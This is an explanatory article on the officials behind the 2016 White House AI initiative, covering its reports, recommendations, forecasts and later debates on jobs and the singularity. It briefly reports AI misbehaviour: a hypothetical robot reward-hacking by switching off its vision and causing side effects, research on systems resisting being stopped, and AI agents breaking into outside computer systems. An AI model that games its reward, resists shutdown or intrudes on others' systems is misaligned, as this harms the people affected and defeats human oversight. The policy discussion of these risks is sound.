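# The officials behind the Obama administration's 2016 AI initiative

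## What the 2016 White House AI initiative was and who ran it

In 2016 a small group of officials in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, ran the US government's first broad effort on artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Between May and December they held public workshops, collected written comments and helped produce three reports, one each on general AI policy, federal research and the economy.

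The four best-known of these officials are John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser and the director of OSTP; Megan Smith, the US Chief Technology Officer (CTO); Ed Felten, one of Smith's deputies; and Terah Lyons, Smith's policy advisor. They are linked more by a line of responsibility than by any shared doctrine. Felten and Lyons ran the public consultation and the committee work, and Holdren and Smith put their names to the result. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, worked alongside them, as did several scientists from federal agencies.

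### The offices

Congress created OSTP in 1976, three years after President Nixon abolished the previous White House science office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2016), the law requires its director to advise the president on the scientific side of national questions, evaluate the federal research effort and help the budget office review agencies' proposed research spending. The Senate must confirm the director, and as of 2016 no director had served in the Cabinet. Holdren was also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. Congress can require the OSTP director to testify, but the assistant may decline, which allows for confidential advice.

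The second post put Holdren in charge of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a set of committees through which the White House coordinates science policy across departments and agencies. In June 2016, as the AI work was getting started, the Congressional Research Service reported that some experts thought the NSTC had too little authority over those agencies.

The CTO's office was the newest of the three. Obama had promised during his campaign to appoint a chief technology officer, and he placed the post inside OSTP. *Exit Memo* (Holdren and Smith, 2017), their joint account of the office's work, describes the CTO's mission as advising the president and senior staff on how to use data, technology and innovation for the public's benefit. Smith held the rank of Assistant to the President, as Holdren did in his second post.

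### Who answered to whom

The AI work ran through a new body, the NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Felten co-chaired it with Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Lyons was its executive secretary. *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Garris, shows that the subcommittee sat under the NSTC's Committee on Technology, which sat under the NSTC, which Holdren chaired. Felten therefore reported to Smith as her deputy and to Holdren through the NSTC.

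Twenty departments and agencies had seats on the subcommittee, from Transportation and Labor to the CIA and the National Security Agency, along with seven White House offices. Garris listed seven functions. Members were to:

- advise the White House on federal AI efforts
- coordinate the use of AI in government operations
- support the coordination of federal research
- help agencies with common questions such as testing, standards and privacy
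- bring AI into federal efforts to diversify the technical workforce
- publish a research strategy
- report on the state of AI inside and outside government

The three reports came from three different groups. Between May and September, the AI subcommittee drafted the main one, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016, "the October report"). The Committee on Technology reviewed it and concurred, and Holdren and Smith signed the covering letter. A separate task force wrote the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* ("the research plan"). Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, who directed the intelligence agencies' research arm, co-chaired that task force, and Garris was a member. The December report on jobs and the economy went out under the name of the Executive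 Office of the President.

The October report is a joint text that passed through a committee of 27 agencies and offices, so a sentence in it is poor evidence of what Felten or Holdren personally believed. The covering letter, which two people signed, and the announcement of the initiative, which Felten signed alone, are better evidence of their signers' views.

### From the May announcement to the December report

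Felten announced the initiative on 3 May 2016, in a text that appears in full in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). He promised four public workshops, a public report later in the year, and a new subcommittee that would meet the following week. The subcommittee's charter took effect on 6 May. Much of the announcement concerned using AI to improve government services. Felten wanted agencies to try pilot projects in fields that had traditionally used little technology, such as social welfare and criminal justice.

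OSTP held each workshop with a university or a research association:

- 24 May, Seattle: law and governance, with the University of Washington
- 7 June, Washington, DC: AI for social good, with two computing research associations
- 23 June, Palo Alto: emerging topics, with Stanford University, at the Global Entrepreneurship Summit
- 28 June, Pittsburgh: safety and control, with Carnegie Mellon University
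- 7 July, New York: social and economic impacts, with New York University

The October report counts five sessions because it includes the one in Palo Alto as well as the four that Felten had announced. More than 2,000 people attended in person, and more than 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. Most of the speakers were specialists. The Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists the law professors Ryan Calo and Jack Balkin and the AI researchers Oren Etzioni and Pedro Domingos among the speakers in Seattle.

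On 27 June the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited written comments from the public in its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which listed Lyons as the contact. It covered eleven topics, including legal questions, safety, gaps in research, training data and the use of prizes to speed up useful applications. Respondents had until 22 July to submit up to 2,000 words. OSTP received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies, and Felten and Lyons (2016) released them on 6 September.

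The White House published the October report and the research plan on 12 October. The third document, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) (the December report), followed on 20 December. Obama left office on 20 January 2017, 100 days after the October publications.

### What the initiative could and could not do

The officials could convene people, coordinate agencies and make recommendations. They could not make rules for companies, because Congress has given that power to agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft. OSTP could argue for more research funding, but only Congress could appropriate it. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015.

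The 23 recommendations in the October report reflect this position. Nineteen address federal bodies, and the other four address institutions in general, industry, universities and professional societies. Nearly all use the word "should". An agency head who ignored one would have risked, at most, displeasing an administration that was about to leave office.

Some of the advice led to action. Recommendation 15 called for a follow-on study of automation and jobs by the end of the year, which the December report provided. In June 2018, under President Trump, OSTP and a new committee on AI approved a working group to coordinate federal AI research. NITRD (2018), the research-coordination programme that housed the group, described the decision as carrying out a recommendation of the 2016 research plan. By then, the AI subcommittee, whose original charter ran only to July 2017, had been reconstituted.

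### The 23 recommendations

| Subject | Numbers | What the subcommittee recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 1–2 | Apply AI to social problems; release government data that can train AI systems |
| AI inside government | 3–4 | Build agencies' capacity to use AI; share good practice among federal staff |
| Regulation and transport | 5–9 | Bring technical experts into regulation; rotate staff between sectors; share safety data; modernise air traffic control; adapt the rules for automated vehicles and drones |
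| Monitoring | 10–12 | Follow AI progress at home and abroad, with particular attention to milestones |
| Research and workforce | 13–14 | Fund basic and long-term research; study the supply and diversity of AI workers |
| Economy | 15 | Publish a follow-on report on jobs by the end of 2016 |
| Fairness and safety | 16–19 | Demand evidence where AI affects individuals; teach ethics with AI; develop AI safety engineering |
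| International affairs and security | 20–23 | Plan and deepen international engagement; link AI and cybersecurity work; finish a single policy on autonomous weapons |

The general approach to regulation is not a numbered item, but it shapes several that are. When a company adds AI to a product such as a car or an aircraft, regulators should weigh the risks that AI removes as well as those it adds. If existing rules already cover those risks, regulators should ask whether the rules are adequate or need adapting. If a new requirement would raise costs or slow down a useful innovation, officials should look for a less burdensome version that preserves safety and fair competition.

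The working example was drones, which a federal rule allowed to make widespread non-recreational flights from August 2016. The drones had to weigh under 55 pounds and fly only in daylight, at 400 feet or below, within sight of a licensed operator and never over people. The aviation agency planned to relax these limits as evidence of safe operation accumulated. This method suits a product that already has a regulator, but it offers much less guidance for an AI system that no agency oversees.

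According to the October report, the general consensus among those who answered the request for information was that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. The 161 respondents were volunteers, some of them companies with a stake in the answer, and were not a sample of the public. In September 2025, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) issued a narrower request for information, asking which existing federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The 2016 officials had also worried about the cost of rules, but they asked whether the rules gave enough protection as well.

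Recommendation 5 was meant to ensure that agencies have people who can answer that question. It said that agencies should include senior technical experts when they set policy for products that use AI, with enough "seats at the table" to influence decisions. The subcommittee wanted agency leaders to work with staff who know the existing rules and people who know AI. Leaders could recruit the experts or find them among their own staff. Recommendation 6 added exchange schemes that let government temporarily borrow people from universities and other institutions.

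Recommendations 16 and 17 concern AI that helps to make consequential decisions about individuals. Recommendation 16 is that federal agencies should take extra care to ensure that such systems work and are fair, based on evidence from testing. Recommendation 17 extends this to state and local governments that buy AI systems with federal grants. The federal government does not run most of the country's courts and police forces, but it helps to pay for them, so it has some leverage through the terms of its grants. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published evidence that a commercial tool some judges used to predict reoffending gave racially biased scores, a case that came up repeatedly at the workshops.

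The October report uses an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to show why agencies should ask for evidence even when developers mean well. Suppose an online service trains a model to spot false names. Invented names tend to be unusual, so the model learns to treat a first name that occurs only once in the data as suspicious. That rule may work well across the whole population. But in a small ethnic group with its own first names, many real names will also occur only once, and the model will reject them more often. This can happen without anyone intending it, and even if the data represent the population accurately, because the group is small. A good overall accuracy figure would hide the problem. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, argued at the Pittsburgh workshop that because AI algorithms are so opaque, the best protection against unintended results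 was to list the possible bad outcomes and test for each. The wording of the two recommendations is a weakness, because "extra care" and "sufficiently transparent" leave each agency to decide how much evidence is enough.

In Recommendation 19, the subcommittee called on AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to build a mature field of AI safety engineering. It thought that much of machine learning was still a craft, in which practitioners relied on intuition and experiment because there was little theory. Builders of aircraft, bridges and power plants had passed through that stage long before, and had learned how to check a design against its requirements and how to make a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. AI adds a difficulty because a system that behaves well in the laboratory will meet situations outside it that no designer foresaw.

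For the technical problems the subcommittee drew on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues had published in June 2016. Its running example is a cleaning robot, and the October report quotes the paper's list of five problems at length:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** the designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
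- **Scalable oversight:** it must tell rubbish from lost property without asking a person every time.
- **Safe exploration:** it may experiment with ways of mopping, but must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

Amodei, then at Google Brain and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, presented the work in Pittsburgh. The programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists him as a speaker at a technical session on 27 June, the day before the public workshop. Felten spoke on both days.

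The October report treated general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person at all cognitive tasks, as decades away or more, but it still supported research on longer-term risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, had submitted comments, and its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising". Recommendation 19 came with no budget and gave no federal agency the lead. Government money for safety research would have to come through the research plan, which made the safety and security of AI systems one of its seven strategies.

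## John Holdren, Megan Smith and Jason Furman: the senior officials

Furman has argued about AI at length under his own name. Holdren and Smith left much less on record, and their firmest statements are in letters they signed together. One letter includes a forecast about human-level AI covering the period to 2036.

### John Holdren

Holdren is a physicist who began working on fusion energy in 1966, wrote his master's thesis at MIT on plasma physics, and spent much of his later career on energy and climate policy. In the AI initiative, he chaired the council above Felten's subcommittee and signed the covering letters of the October and December reports.

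He said little about AI beyond that. In mid-December 2016, days before the December report came out, he gave a long interview about his eight years in office. Scientific American's *Exit Interview* (2017) covers climate, coal, fusion, Mars, unreliable research and brain science, but not AI. The nearest topic is a plan to gather the medical data of a million volunteers. Holdren thought the benefits of big data justified some risk if officials worked hard to limit the harm, and he warned that new technology could make it possible to identify people in anonymous records.

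Holdren recalled in the interview that when he started in fusion, people expected it to work by 1980. By 1980 they expected it in 2000, and by 2000 they thought it was 35 years away. He still wanted the government to spend some money on it, because the potential benefit was large and finding out whether it would work was fairly cheap. He didn't apply the lesson to AI, but his experience gave him good reason to distrust a promise that a hard technology was 20 years off.

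In 2017 he returned to Harvard, where he has worked mainly on climate, energy and the Arctic.

### Megan Smith

Smith, an engineer with two degrees from MIT, was a vice-president at Google before Obama made her CTO in 2014. Joi Ito, who then ran the MIT Media Lab, discussed AI with Obama for *Wired* magazine in 2016. According to Robohub's *President Obama discusses artificial intelligence with Media Lab Director Joi Ito* (2016), Ito counted Smith and her deputies among the president's "amazing team".

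Smith's main cause has been widening the range of people who build technology. The October report, though a joint text, makes that case for AI. Women made up 18% of computer science graduates, down from 37% in 1984, and 13.7% of those who attended one of the largest AI research conferences in 2015. Black and Hispanic Americans were also severely under-represented. Many commenters told OSTP that this would affect the products as well as the workforce, because a team with a narrow range of experience is more likely to miss a bias. That seems plausible for the false-name detector in Hardt's example, since an engineer with a rare first name might well have tried it out. But the National Science and Technology Council admitted that research on how the make-up of the workforce affects AI systems was still limited. In Recommendation 14, it therefore called for a study of the supply of AI workers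 before any particular remedy.

After leaving government, Smith founded shift7, a company that tries to get more people, and a wider range of people, to apply technology to social and economic problems.

### The 20-year forecast

In their October 2016 letter, Holdren and Smith wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to show broadly applicable intelligence equal to a person's within 20 years. The main text's estimate of decades or more followed what the Committee on Technology called the consensus of private-sector experts. Holdren and Smith signed the December letter with Furman and two other White House officials. It repeated the sentence but changed "very unlikely" to "unlikely", and gave no reason for the change.

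The evidence for "very unlikely" was thin. The October report cites a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which half the respondents gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. A researcher who gave exactly even odds and thought each year from 2016 equally likely would have put the chance by 2036 at about 42%. To put it at 10%, the researcher would have had to assign 40 percentage points to the last four years. The subcommittee fairly called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, but that uncertainty was a poor reason to be confident that human-level AI wouldn't arrive by 2036.

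Holdren told his interviewer that he used to teach students to trust a result when several lines of evidence converge on it. The AI forecast rested mostly on expert opinion, which, according to the report, ranged from 2030 to centuries away. The subcommittee also knew that such forecasts had a poor record. One review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put general AI about 20 years ahead. Another study found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip, which is a reason to doubt confident sceptics as well as enthusiasts.

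There was also a technical argument that each use of narrow AI seemed to need its own methods, so no single solution could cover them all. This was a reasonable description of the field in 2016, but it is the part that has held up least well, because a single language model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions.

### Would the right policies have been the same either way?

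The committee also held that long-term concerns about super-intelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", which, if true, would make the date hardly matter. It reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified: tackle existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund some research on the later ones.

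This argument was better in 2016 than it may look now. Several of the people most worried about general AI were asking for much the same things. Nate Soares of MIRI advised OSTP against broad regulation and in favour of technical research. Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, sent in four research topics he thought were ready for funding. Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were already among the five problems Amodei and his colleagues had listed. MIRI called the report's recommendations on general AI "reasonable" and hoped they would start a longer conversation.

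The two sets of policies start to diverge in the other half of Bostrom's list. He wanted research on interruptibility, which means ensuring that a system has no incentive to resist being stopped, and on value learning, which means working out what people want when they don't say so clearly. Neither is urgent for software that recommends films, but a government that took the fears seriously would have funded both early.

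The pace of progress is a much bigger difference. Recommendation 13 called for a steady increase in AI research. Faster progress is mostly a gain if the fears are unfounded, but if they are justified, it leaves less time for safety work to catch up, and slowing down might be worth a great deal. This became a dispute in September 2026, when Amodei urged AI companies to hold back their work on capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. President Trump played down the need for his administration to act. He said that those raising the alarm were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to the Associated Press in *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), and that he did not want to lose the lead over China. The two sides wanted different policies in large part because they disagreed about whether the fears were justified.

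The aviation agency could learn by trial, letting small drones fly under tight limits and relaxing those limits as evidence came in, because a drone crash does limited damage. But if a system might escape human control, officials need that evidence before the first serious failure.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticized the October report within weeks of its publication. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to a line saying that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought AI should be compared to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He expected AI to eventually do every job better and more cheaply, and he feared a world in which rich people could buy far greater intelligence than everyone else. He argued that OSTP asked for too little openness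 because it underestimated AI. Recommendation 17 covered federally funded state and local systems, but Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system.

Hibbard anticipated the objection that openness would teach criminals how to build dangerous AI. He proposed that governments look for powerful AI systems as they already look for nuclear and biological weapons. That would be a large and intrusive programme, justified only if AI is as important as he thought. He also argued that engineers will eventually build better brains because brains are physical, but this reasoning doesn't establish when. He suspected that OSTP's staff knew better and wanted to avoid alarming people, but he offered no evidence.

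So the committee's claim was true of cheap measures that were useful anyway, such as safety research and hiring experts, but not of costly ones that only a serious danger would justify. It also depended on the forecast more than the committee acknowledged, because the right policies stay almost the same only while general AI is far enough away for a government to wait and change course later.

### The milestones

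Recommendations 10 to 12 were the protection against a wrong forecast. The AI subcommittee was to report regularly to senior officials on progress, above all on milestones that might signal a leap in ability. The government was to watch other countries for the same signs, and companies were to tell it when they expected to reach a milestone soon. At the workshops, researchers suggested three kinds of sign:

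- **Broader tasks:** one system handles a wide range of loosely defined work, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does.
- **Unified methods:** a single method covers problems that used to need several.
- **Transfer learning:** a model that has learned to translate English into Spanish can quickly pick up Chinese to French, or write poetry in Russian.

These milestones were good choices. General-purpose language models have since done the translation and the poetry, using one basic method for work that once needed many. The subcommittee did not say what the government should do when a milestone was reached. It recognized that competition might make companies more secretive and their progress harder to follow, yet Recommendation 12 relied on companies to report their progress voluntarily.

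Obama thought about the problem similarly. In the *Wired* conversation, which MIRI quoted, he said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He saw some value in benchmarks that would show it was coming. If it did come, over three decades or five, he expected "our kids, or our grandkids" to see it and work out what to do.

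Ten years later, at a private fundraising event on 10 September 2026, Obama said that AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it", as Reuters reported in *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026). He urged Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, to prepare a framework for a public debate on AI if the party won the November elections. He also wanted the 2028 presidential candidates to have clear plans for safety and for lost jobs.

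The 20-year forecast has almost ten years left, and Holdren and Smith may still be right about the date. But they had little basis in 2016 for the confidence of their October letter, and that confidence is harder to justify now that language models show two of the three signs that researchers had suggested watching for. The word "unlikely," used in December, is easier to defend.

### Jason Furman's case for more AI

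Furman, an economist, was a junior staffer at the Council of Economic Advisers under President Clinton and chaired it from 2013 to early 2017. On 7 July 2016 he gave a talk titled "Is This Time Different?" at the New York workshop. Many people there were worried about what AI would do to workers, but Furman said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of" it.

Furman's reasoning starts from productivity, the amount a worker produces in an hour. Over the long run, productivity largely determines living standards, because people who produce more per hour can earn more or work less. If machines were replacing people on a large scale, output per hour should have been rising quickly. He saw plenty of innovation in robotics and AI over the previous decade, but thought it would have to come much faster to "really move the dial" on productivity.

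The October report cites a study of 17 countries in which robots added about 0.4 percentage points to annual economic growth between 1993 and 2007, just over a tenth of total growth. Furman's council also calculated that doubling or even tripling the country's spending on research of all kinds would pay for itself in growth. A company that funds basic research bears the whole cost while others share the benefit, so companies do too little of it. Studies estimate that actual research spending is between a quarter and a half of the best level.

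The argument is strong on average incomes but deals less with who gets the gains, a question the December report addressed.

### The December report on jobs

Furman signed this report with Holdren, Smith and the heads of the White House's domestic and economic policy councils. The Executive Office of the President found that researchers' estimates of the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two ranged from 9% to 47%. Closing or shrinking businesses already eliminated about 6% of American jobs each quarter, while other businesses created slightly more. Even if 47% of jobs disappeared within ten years, the losses would average a little over 1% a quarter.

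That comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because a waiter whose restaurant closes can often find work at another restaurant, while a worker whose occupation disappears has to learn a new one. The White House team accepted that much would depend on how fast jobs were lost and whether they were in occupations that are hard to leave.

The team expected the losses to fall mostly on people with low pay, few skills and little education, which would hold down their wages and widen inequality. In the 19th century, by contrast, factories had replaced skilled craftsmen with machines and less skilled workers, and inequality fell. Computers had the opposite effect in the late 20th century, taking over routine work such as filing and switchboard operation and raising the value of people who solved problems for a living. The team expected AI to continue this pattern in the near term. It also described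 a worse possibility, in which a few dominant companies and their owners took most of the gains.

The team recommended that the government invest in AI and keep its markets competitive, educate and train people for the jobs that remained, and support workers who had to move. The support for workers was the most ambitious part and included stronger unemployment insurance, wage insurance, emergency aid for families in crisis, more bargaining power for workers and changes to the tax system. If AI displaced a large share of workers, later governments would have to consider creating jobs directly. All of these proposals depended on Obama's successors. Most would have been Democratic policy without AI, and the team said openly that most were worth doing anyway.

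### Furman on regulation and jobs since 2017

Furman moved to Harvard, where he is a professor of economic policy, and kept writing about AI. In *AI and the Economy* (2018), he and Seamans found a large increase in AI activity, based on robot shipments, start-ups and patents. They thought AI could raise productivity growth but have mixed effects on workers, particularly in the short run.

Furman turned to regulation in a later essay, *Regulating AI*, written no earlier than late 2024. He noted that productivity growth had still not risen. Estimates of AI's future contribution ranged from 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, which would make the economy about 1% to 10% larger after a decade. He thought policy would help determine the outcome.

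He set out six principles, several of which continue the approach of 2016. He wanted regulators to weigh the harm of delay, such as deaths from cancers that a delayed drug might have cured, alongside the risks of AI. They should compare self-driving cars with human drivers rather than with perfection. Existing agencies should handle AI in their own fields, because the largest companies could gain influence over a single AI regulator. He was suspicious of rules that big technology companies support, since such rules can keep out competitors. He also wanted Congress to override the growing number of state AI laws, and officials to remove obstacles to building data centres and power plants. He favoured training, wage subsidies and more redistributive taxes to address lost jobs and inequality, since he doubted that any regulator could predict which inventions would replace workers.

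This is a sensible scheme for AI in cars and medical devices. It helps much less with the cases that had alarmed people by September 2026, when, as Reuters noted, AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. No single industry's regulator covers such agents, and none of the six principles deals with a system its developer can't control. Weighing harms against benefits is also hard when the main harm is a disaster whose probability nobody knows.

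Furman's view on jobs has become more worried and more specific. In October 2026 he told the news site Axios that if he were running the council again and had to choose between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. Irwin (2026) collected the replies, many of them hostile, in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, said that presidents want to know how a set of figures fits their agenda, and that AI is bad at judging the mood in a room. Claudia Sahm, formerly of the Federal Reserve, pointed out that Furman's own junior staff had gone on to senior posts in government and research, and asked where the next generation would come from without those junior jobs.

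Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, regretted the example and went further, arguing that about ten people with AI could do most of what his council of 35 had done. He used his own career as evidence. As a junior staffer in the 1990s he tracked data, wrote short memos and helped with speeches, and he thought AI under senior direction could do 95% of it. The other 5% included fetching a new tie for Joseph Stiglitz, then the council's chairman, after a spill. As chairman himself, Furman spent his time briefing the president, testifying to Congress and persuading people, which AI couldn't do for him.

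Furman did not think seniority determined whose job was safe from AI. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, which manages the White House policy process, may be safer than senior economists at his old Council of Economic Advisers, because the junior staff spend their days running meetings and building coalitions. General measures of AI exposure, such as those Felten later worked on, would probably miss such differences.

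This partly answers Bernstein, since Furman's remaining ten people would do the work of reading the room. It doesn't answer Sahm, but Furman hardly disagrees with her. He credits that first job with making him who he is, and treats whether AI *should* replace such staff as a separate and more important question. The most direct challenge came from Casey Mulligan, an economist in both Trump administrations, who had built AI tools at two federal offices. He found that the offices needed more economists afterwards, because faster and better research increased the demand for it. Two offices provide limited evidence, though Furman's own claim rests on a thought experiment about a single office.

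In the December 2016 report, his team expected automation to fall hardest on people with low pay and little education. Ten years later, his leading example of the workers he worried about was a room full of economists who had doctorates or were working toward one.

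## Ed Felten: the computer scientist

Felten is a Princeton computer scientist who specialised in security and privacy. He was chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission before becoming Smith's deputy in 2015. While Furman asks how AI will affect an office or an economy, Felten has written more about how fast AI itself can improve.

In his May 2016 announcement of the initiative, Felten wrote that current AI handled only narrow tasks and was nothing like people's adaptable intelligence. Even so, he expected it to help doctors diagnose disease, help teachers fit lessons to each student, and run self-driving cars that could save thousands of lives. He also raised concerns about job losses, safety and difficult regulatory questions. He warned that AI systems could behave in surprising ways just as people were coming to rely on them to advise on decisions and operate machinery.

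Those are worries about narrow AI. In early 2018, a year after leaving the White House, Felten argued against the larger fear.

### Why self-improvement might not be enough

Felten argued against the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will suddenly explode and change human life beyond prediction, in four posts on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task could design a better machine than itself, and that machine could do the same. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, but Felten seriously doubted it.

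In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, published by Princeton CITP, Felten began by distinguishing exponential growth from a singularity. A quantity grows exponentially when its increase is proportional to its size, like a bank balance earning interest. In a mathematical singularity, the quantity reaches infinity by a finite date, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect machine intelligence to grow that way.

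Ordinary exponential growth can be slow. A balance earning 1% a year takes about 70 years to double. Even fast growth may have modest effects. Computing power had grown by about 60% a year for fifty years, a ten-billion-fold increase, without fundamentally changing human existence. Felten's explanation was that people want health or comfort, not computation, and that each further doubling of computing power does less for either.

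He then looked for the same pattern in AI and found it in chess. The Elo system rates players by their results against each other. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64% of the available points, with a win counting as one and a draw as a half. A 200-point lead raises the expected score to about 76%, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 91%.

The ratings of the best chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, by about 50 points a year. Over that time computing power doubled roughly every 18 months, and chess algorithms improved at a similar exponential rate. Each doubling of computing power, together with better software, therefore added about 75 points. In 30 years computing power doubled 20 times, growing about a millionfold, while ratings rose by about 1,500 points.

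In the second Princeton CITP post, Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. He supposed that a machine's rate of self-improvement depends on the logarithm of its intelligence. In an invented example, a machine with an intelligence of 1,024 units, or 2 to the 10th power, would gain 10 units a year. A machine about a thousand times more intelligent would gain only 20, whereas under exponential growth it would gain about a thousand times as much as the first machine. Under Felten's assumption, intelligence after a time T grows like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line, so the machine could keep improving itself forever without an intelligence explosion.

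As a specialist, Felten found it "very plausible" that machine design works this way, but he did not claim to know. He called it a question for computational complexity theory, the study of how much more a computer can achieve with more resources. He concluded that believers in the singularity had the burden of proof. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) similarly argued that the hypothesis rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't supported.

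### The choice of scale

Readers objected that Felten's straight line depended on the scale he had chosen. He replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) and conceded the mathematical point. Exponentiating Elo ratings produces an equivalent scale, which he called ExpElo. It predicts the same results from the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference. If a program gains 50 Elo points every year, its ExpElo rating rises by about a third every year, so the same games show linear growth on one scale and exponential growth on the other.

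Felten defended Elo as the natural choice because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about the singularity, and because the US Chess Federation spaces its classes of player 200 points apart. These reasons show that Elo is convenient for ranking people, but not that a step from 2,800 to 3,000 is the same amount of *intelligence* as a step from 1,000 to 1,200. One reader, Sami Liedes, argued that chess results can only put players in order, so any number attached to the order is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess" but that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images a system gets wrong.

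The same dispute has continued into the 2020s. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares two popular measures of recent models. Progress looks like a shallow straight line on an index that combines benchmark scores, but it curves upwards on time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. If time horizon measured capability directly, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor, 4.6, would be larger than all earlier progress in AI put together.

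### Steady gains can still overtake people

Another objection, which holds on any scale, is that linear improvement was enough to put chess programs beyond human competition. The best human players are rated around 2,850, and Felten put the program Stockfish at about 3,400. Human and computer ratings come from different pools, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of 550 rating points would leave the world champion with about 4% of the points in their games. A program that gains 50 rating points a year would go from matching the champion to taking 91% of the points in eight years.

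Felten also expected chess computers' ratings to level off soon. A player who always makes the best move cannot improve, and research by Ken Regan put such a player's rating at about 3,600. That is still about 750 points above the best human players. If the limits on scientific research or political persuasion are as far above human ability, they offer little reassurance about AI.

He came closest to this problem in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*. There he considered tasks in which a system is either right or wrong, and assumed that AI's error rate falls exponentially while the human rate stays constant. In an invented example, doctors misread 50 scans in 1,000, while a program's errors halve each year, from 100 to 50 to 25 to 12. The program is useless until it catches up with the doctors. The following year it prevents 25 errors, half the most it could ever prevent. The gains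 then shrink each year, so over decades the benefit looks like a single step.

A reader asked whether such a step was a kind of singularity. For one task, such as reading scans, it plainly isn't. But if AI passed people at most tasks within a few years, life could change as abruptly as believers in the singularity expect, without any curve going to infinity. Felten ended by promising to discuss how different AI tasks are connected, in a world where "task-specific AI is all we have". The series stops there, so it doesn't cover those connections, the part of the subject that language models have since made most important.

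Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, disputed an earlier step in the argument in a comment on the first Princeton CITP post. Felten had written that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially. Christiano replied that human population once grew at 0.001% a year, then 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, and that economic output followed a similar path. He agreed that growth must eventually meet limits, but asked whether the economy could first reach growth of 10% or even 100% a year, which he said most people would call a singularity. Felten was right that nothing becomes infinite, but his standard for a singularity was too strict, because even a temporary burst of growth could transform everything.

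A more basic weakness of the chess example is that a program that plays better chess doesn't help anyone write the next one. The improvement came from engineers and faster chips, so the graph shows the results of outside effort. Good's argument is about a machine whose work helps build the next machine, and in 2018 there was almost no evidence on that.

### What AI companies have measured since

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published in September 2026, reported that the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of their own. People still chose the priorities, and had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

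In November OpenAI followed with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers had also changed which tasks they handed over, which may explain part of the gain. Agents now ran for 5.7 working days per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase.

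"Jagged" refers to the difference between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference, the running of finished models. This partly supports Felten. OpenAI itself expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and slow down the rest, which is a good reason to expect large gains in one input to produce smaller gains in the result.

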